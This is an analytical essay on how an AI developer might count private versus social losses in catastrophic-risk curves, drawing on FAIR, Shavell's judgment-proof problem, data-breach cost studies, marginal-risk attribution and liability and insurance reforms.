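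A developer could state such a tolerance in both deaths and dollars without putting a monetary value on a death. The invented developer might accept a yearly chance of up to 0.2% for an incident that kills more than 50 people, and the same for one that costs more than $1 billion. Its chance of each is about 0.1%, so it would be within both limits. But event B, which has a 2% yearly chance of killing 40 people, would not count towards either limit.

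## Should a developer's curve count harm to third parties and to humanity?

So far the invented developer's curve has included the losses of everyone affected, which together are called the social loss. A company's risk department would normally count only the company's own losses, called the private loss. At $14.2 million per death, the developer's social loss averages $14.4 billion a year. Its private loss averages about a hundredth of that.

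### How companies usually count

Many companies estimate cyber risk with a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from the industry consortium The Open Group, defines risk as the probable frequency and size of the losses that a "primary stakeholder" will bear. The primary stakeholder is the person or organisation that owns the asset at risk or is accountable for it. The standard lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation.

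Harm to anyone other than the company counts only if it leads to a reaction that costs the company money. In one of the standard's examples, criminals break into a payment processor and use its customers' details for fraud. The analysis leaves out the customers' losses. If the customers sue, the analyst treats them as new "threat agents" attacking the processor's finances, and counts what the processor spends in response. The analyst treats fines the same way. FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* explains that such losses are secondary because they come from outsiders' reactions, even though the company pays them directly.

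Outsiders also have to find out who harmed them before they can make a company pay. The Open Group gives the example of an employee who uses customer records to commit identity theft. If customers and regulators never trace the theft back to the company, it costs the company nothing.

Suppose event B costs the developer $30 million in repairs and staff time. The victims also have a 40% chance of proving that its system was responsible, and if they do, it pays them $600 million. If B happens, the expected private loss is 30 + 40% × 600, or $270 million, while the social loss is $1.07 billion. By keeping worse records, the developer could cut the chance of proof to 20%. This would reduce its expected loss to $150 million, but the same 40 people would still die.

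The mathematics allows analysts to count harm to outsiders. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) allows non-financial measures, such as the chance that an organisation fails in its mission. Some public bodies hesitate to put dollar values on life-saving work, but ISACA's *Assessing Public Sector Cyber Risk* notes that analysts have long accounted for human life in decisions.

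### A company can't lose more than it has

Even if every victim sued and won, the private loss could be far smaller than the social loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

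Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

But if *y* is less than *H*, and the company cares only about its average result, it will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

The company therefore takes too little care. It also has too much incentive to enter a dangerous business. (Shavell assumes that care takes effort and doesn't use up the company's assets.)

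Suppose the invented developer has $500 billion of equity (the value of its owners' stake) and courts make it pay for all the harm it causes, at $14.2 million per death.

| Event | Social loss | Private loss | Expected social loss per year | Expected private loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| B | $1.07 billion | $1.07 billion | $21 million | $21 million |
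| C | $91 billion | $91 billion | $91 million | $91 million |
| D | $1.43 quadrillion | $500 billion | $14.3 billion | $5 million |
| All four | | | $14.4 billion | $137 million |

D is by far the worst event for society but matters least to the company. The $1 billion safeguard that halves the chance of D prevents about $7.2 billion of expected social loss a year, but saves the developer only $2.5 million. A 1 in 10 million yearly chance of human extinction would add $50,000 a year to the private total.

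A director might not notice the difference between the private and social curves, because they are identical up to $500 billion. Both show a 2.1% chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year. Beyond $500 billion, the private curve drops to zero, while the social curve continues at 1 in 100,000 out to $1.43 quadrillion.

The shareholders would lose the $500 billion, but it would not go to the victims. Much of an AI company's equity is an estimate of future profits, which would disappear after a disaster like D. Event C's victims might also have trouble collecting $91 billion from a company whose shares had just collapsed.

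A developer with less to lose has a lower private loss curve, even if its systems are just as dangerous. With only $50 billion of equity, the developer's expected private loss would fall from $137 million to $92 million a year. A large company could also lower its curve by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. After a 1990 American law effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills, shipping companies and cargo owners soon began looking for ways to reduce their exposure.

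Companies in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. No insurer could sell full cover for event D, but at a fair price it would cost $14.3 billion a year, and all but $5 million of that would protect other people.

The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the developer with $50 billion of equity could halve the chance of C for $30 million a year, preventing $45.5 million of expected social loss. Under strict liability, it would save only $25 million in expected liability, so it would refuse. But under negligence, if courts treated the safeguard as the minimum of reasonable care, buying it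 would free the developer from $50 million of expected liability, so it would accept.

The drawback is that the careful developer then pays nothing if C happens anyway. Other people bear the remaining $45.5 million of expected loss, which is left out of the private curve. As Shavell notes, a negligence rule can therefore encourage companies to do too much of a dangerous activity, even when they could afford to pay for the harm.

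### Who pays after a data breach?

Data breaches provide some evidence of how much private and social losses differ. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, used six American surveys with 41,091 victims of identity theft. For each victim, they counted money lost, time spent fixing the problem, and health care for the resulting distress. They compared the number of victims in the six months before a large breach with the number in the six months starting two months after it.

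For the breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, they found 88,956 extra victims a month at $1,110 each, or $592.7 million in total. They reached higher estimates by projecting how many of the stolen records criminals would eventually use.

| Breach | Settlement | Cost to victims, low estimate | Cost to victims, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | $107 million | $592.7 million | $179.1 billion |
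| Target, 2013 | $18.5 million | $305.8 million | $4.06 billion |
| Equifax, 2017 | Up to $700 million | $263.8 million | $1.72 billion |

The high estimate for Heartland is not credible because it implies 171.8 million victims from about 130 million stolen records. The low estimate is also shaky. The months after the breach fall between the 2008 and 2012 surveys, and Alkarmi and colleagues filled such gaps by assuming a steady rate of change. Nearly three quarters of victims didn't know how criminals had obtained their information, so nobody can match most thefts to a particular breach.

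The comparison leaves out what the companies spent on investigations and lost in sales, which exaggerates the gap between private and social loss, but it also counts only identity theft, which understates the gap. The results still suggest that the companies' settlements with victims and governments can be a poor measure of the harm. Target's came to about a sixteenth of the low estimate, while Equifax's could exceed the low estimate by more than $400 million.

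A private loss can be larger than the social loss. If event A drove customers to rivals with equally good products, the developer might lose $1 billion in profits that the rivals would gain. The developer's accountants should count that $1 billion, but someone adding up society's losses should not.

### The case for counting only the developer's losses

Lenders and insurers need the private curve. A lender wants to know whether the developer will survive to repay a loan, and in the example only event D would bankrupt the developer. An insurer that has sold the developer $1 billion of liability cover wants to know how likely it is to have to pay a claim. Including the $71 billion value of the deaths in event C would mislead both unless the developer had to pay that amount.

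Counting only private losses also avoids double counting, because the curve includes payments to the bereaved but not the value of the deaths.

There is also a political argument for counting only the developer's private losses. Governments can set a price on public harm through a process that citizens can challenge, then impose it on companies through taxes, liability and safety rules. A company that sets its own price takes over a public decision and has an interest in choosing a low figure. On this view, the developer should report its private losses accurately and leave it to the law to make those losses reflect the harm to the public.

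This would be convincing if the law did so. Even if every victim wins in court, liability makes the developer bear only about 3 cents of every $100 of expected loss from D. Unless regulators make it bear the rest, a developer that follows its private curve treats D as a minor risk.

### The case for counting everyone's losses

In economics, harm that a business does to others without paying for it is an externality. When there is one, someone who decides using only the private curve will spend too little on safety, and for D the shortfall is enormous.

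Private accounting also makes some measures look like they improve safety when they don't. If the developer buys insurance against event C, the insurer bears much of the loss and the private curve improves, but C is just as likely and kills just as many people. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their account of how to make AI safer, although general risk management standards allow it.

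Several codes and laws already ask companies to look beyond their own losses. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, let companies assess human rights within their ordinary risk systems if they consider risks to people as well as to the business. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use a "double materiality" test, which requires a company to report how social and environmental problems affect its finances and how its activities affect people and the environment. The EU has since greatly reduced the number of companies that must report, but has kept both halves of the test. California's SB 53 likewise defines catastrophic risk by harm to people and property rather than by the developer's own losses.

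Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with a public benefit named in its charter. Injured strangers can't enforce this duty, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. The law also doesn't set how much weight each interest should receive.

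For event D, the exact weight given to outsiders' losses hardly matters. The $1 billion safeguard saves the developer $2.5 million a year and everyone else about $7.1 billion. The developer should buy it if the directors value a dollar lost by an outsider at 14 cents or more of the company's own money. Directors who refuse must either give outsiders less weight than that or doubt the estimates.

None of these rules requires a loss exceedance curve or a price per death. But a company that promises to benefit humanity would struggle to justify a safety budget that ignores harm to humanity.

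### Do benefits to outsiders cancel the harm?

If the developer counts harm to outsiders, it may want to count benefits to them as well. This question doesn't arise under the FAIR standard, which covers only losses. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities.

Suppose the developer's products are worth $20 billion a year to users beyond what they pay. Subtracting the expected social loss of $14.4 billion leaves a net benefit of $5.6 billion. This calculation is relevant to whether the products should exist at all. Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation for all of humanity. With a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, their planner may choose not to develop transformative AI, which could do all human work, if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated.

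But the benefits don't belong on the loss curve. If the modeller subtracted $20 billion from every year's losses, a year with event B would become a gain of almost $19 billion, and its 40 deaths would disappear from the graph. Only years with C or D would still show a loss. The benefits also don't justify refusing a safeguard, unless the safeguard would reduce them. If users would still get their $20 billion with the safeguard, the developer should compare only the safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents.

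Offsetting harms against benefits makes more sense when both fall on the same people. If an AI system for diagnosing cancer kills 40 patients through its mistakes but saves 400 who would otherwise have died, patients who don't know which group they will be in have good reason to want it. The same argument doesn't work for a chatbot that entertains one group of people and helps a terrorist kill another. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's good works elsewhere do not make up for failing to respect human rights in its own operations.

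### How much of a misuser's harm is the developer's?

If a criminal uses the developer's model to carry out event B, the criminal is clearly to blame. But the deaths may still belong on the developer's curve, because the developer could have made the crime harder.

Anterola and colleagues count only the additional harm, which is the expected harm with the AI model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose event B has a 2% yearly chance with the model and a 0.5% chance without it. The model then adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 expected deaths. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the additional harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, less for one that only trusted customers can use, and possibly more for one whose weights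 anyone can download, because users can remove its safety features.

This method can undercount harm when several developers sell similar models. Suppose that either of two models alone would raise the chance of B from 0.5% to 2%, and that having both raises it no further. Removing just one model would save nobody, so the method counts no additional harm from either, although the two together cause 0.6 expected deaths a year. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's assessments depend on other companies' behaviour through "marginal risk". If a developer counted only marginal risk, its curve could improve because a rival had released something dangerous.

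One solution is to average over the order in which the models might have appeared. Whichever came first would add 1.5 percentage points and the other would add none, so each developer would count 0.75 points. A regulator could then add up the two curves' expected losses without counting any deaths twice or leaving any out.

The marginal figure is still useful for estimating whether one developer's safeguard would reduce harm. If criminals switch to the other developer's model, the safeguard saves no one. That is a good reason for the two companies to act together, or for a regulator to bind both, but it doesn't justify either company recording no harm.

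### Who may set the price?

The developer also needs a value for *v*, and most of the people whose deaths it would price have no say in it. Customers have some influence because, if they know a product is dangerous, they can refuse to buy it or pay less, and the company then bears part of the cost. Shavell (2002) makes a similar distinction in *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, arguing that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can benefit society only when the victims are not the companies' own customers.

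A developer has no authority to decide what strangers' lives are worth, but leaving their deaths out of the curve would value those lives at zero. So the developer should use a value published by a public body, apply it to everyone, and also report the number of deaths.

A legislature could go further and set a minimum value for a human life, leaving companies free to use a higher one. This would also protect a careful company from being undercut by competitors that would otherwise value life less.

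A national minimum wouldn't fully solve the problem for event D, since no country's legislature represents all 100 million victims. The problem is worse for extinction, because the people who would never be born can't vote. This is another reason to state the probability of extinction beside the curves instead of pricing it. A government may also reasonably forbid a product that puts people at risk without their agreement, whatever price is put on the harm.

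### Drawing both curves

The private and social curves serve different purposes, so a developer should build both from the same simulated years. To keep them consistent, the modeller needs to record payments between the developer and its victims separately from the harm. The records for the earlier version of event B would look like this, in millions of dollars.

| | Victims prove the cause | Victims can't prove it |
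|---|---|---|
| Developer's own costs | 30 | 30 |
| Payments to victims | 600 | 0 |
| **Private loss** | **630** | **30** |
| Harm that others are left with | 438 | 1,038 |
| **Social loss** | **1,068** | **1,068** |

The social loss is the same in both columns because a payment moves money from one group to another. The private loss and the harm left with others always add up to the social loss, so nothing counts twice. (This ignores lawyers' fees, which are a real cost to society.)

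If both curves use the same axes, the area between them is the expected loss that other people bear. For the developer with $500 billion of equity and full liability, that area is $14.3 billion a year, nearly all of it from D. If the private curve includes profits lost to rivals, the two curves may cross, and the area between them no longer measures other people's loss. The modeller should then calculate that loss directly from the records.

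A company could publish both curves and still make every decision from the private one, so the directors should say in advance which curve they will use for which decisions. The private curve suits decisions about how much capital to hold and insurance to buy, while the social curve suits decisions about safeguards and whether to release a model. Competition will make this promise hard to keep, because a developer that spends $1 billion a year to save itself $2.5 million has less to spend on new models than a rival that doesn't.

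### Can the law bring the curves together?

Another approach is to change the law so that the developer's private loss comes closer to the social loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary liability can't do this, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. An article in Noema gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is even worse.

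Weil proposes that courts collect some of the money early, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been part of a catastrophe. The developer would pay compensation plus punitive damages for the risk it had taken. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

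In the example, the part of D's expected loss that nobody could collect is about $14.3 billion a year. Event B happens once in 50 years on average, so if it were the only warning of D, each B would have to cost the developer about $715 billion in punitive damages, which is more than all its equity. If A were also a warning, one of the two would happen about every eight years, and each would have to cost $119 billion. The developer could pay that, but for event A it would be nearly 600 times the harm done. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional.

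The awards could also encourage the wrong precautions. The developer can eliminate B for $18 million a year. If punitive damages depended only on whether B happened, the developer would pay the $18 million, avoid the damages and leave D as likely as before. The court therefore has to estimate how likely D was when B happened, and reduce the award if the developer had already bought the safeguard against D. This is difficult for a jury to estimate, which is partly why the proposal relies on technical researchers.

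Some catastrophes may give no warning. A post from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that punitive damages work badly in such cases, because there is no earlier, smaller accident to punish. It also gives an example of harm that liability can't cover at all. A company that advances AI may lead its competitors to hurry and take less care, but a court couldn't sensibly make that company pay for its competitors' accidents.

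Governments could require developers to hold more insurance. Harvard College (2026) describes a version of Weil's framework that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would help most with smaller companies and medium-sized disasters. A developer with $10 billion of equity expects to lose $10 million a year from event C. If it had to insure against the full $91 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected loss, it would pay $91 million a year.

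But insurance can also make companies careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer could probably check whether a developer had installed a particular filter, but it would be much harder to check whether engineers took warnings seriously when they were busy. Requirements can also shut out small companies whose products would do more good than harm.

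Another model is America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear operator buys private insurance and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. An AI version would give developers a reason to worry about one another's safety, since each would pay for the others' disasters. However, the nuclear scheme limits the operators' total liability to roughly $16 billion. With the same limit, the invented developer and its competitors would together pay at most $16 billion for event C, and the victims would bear the other $75 billion unless the government helped. Without a limit, the pool could cover more of C, but five developers that each gave up $500 billion would still cover only about 0.2% of the loss from D.

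Scholars disagree about how much to rely on such reforms. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability should play the main part. In the example, Weil's view fits A, B and C fairly well, because the developer can pay for them. The case for regulation is stronger for D, because no payment after the event could be large enough.

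A government could also charge for the risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the invented developer had to pay $14.3 billion a year for the losses from D that nobody could collect later. The $1 billion safeguard would halve that charge, so the developer would buy it. The government would need its own estimate of D's probability, because the developer could lower the charge by understating the risk.
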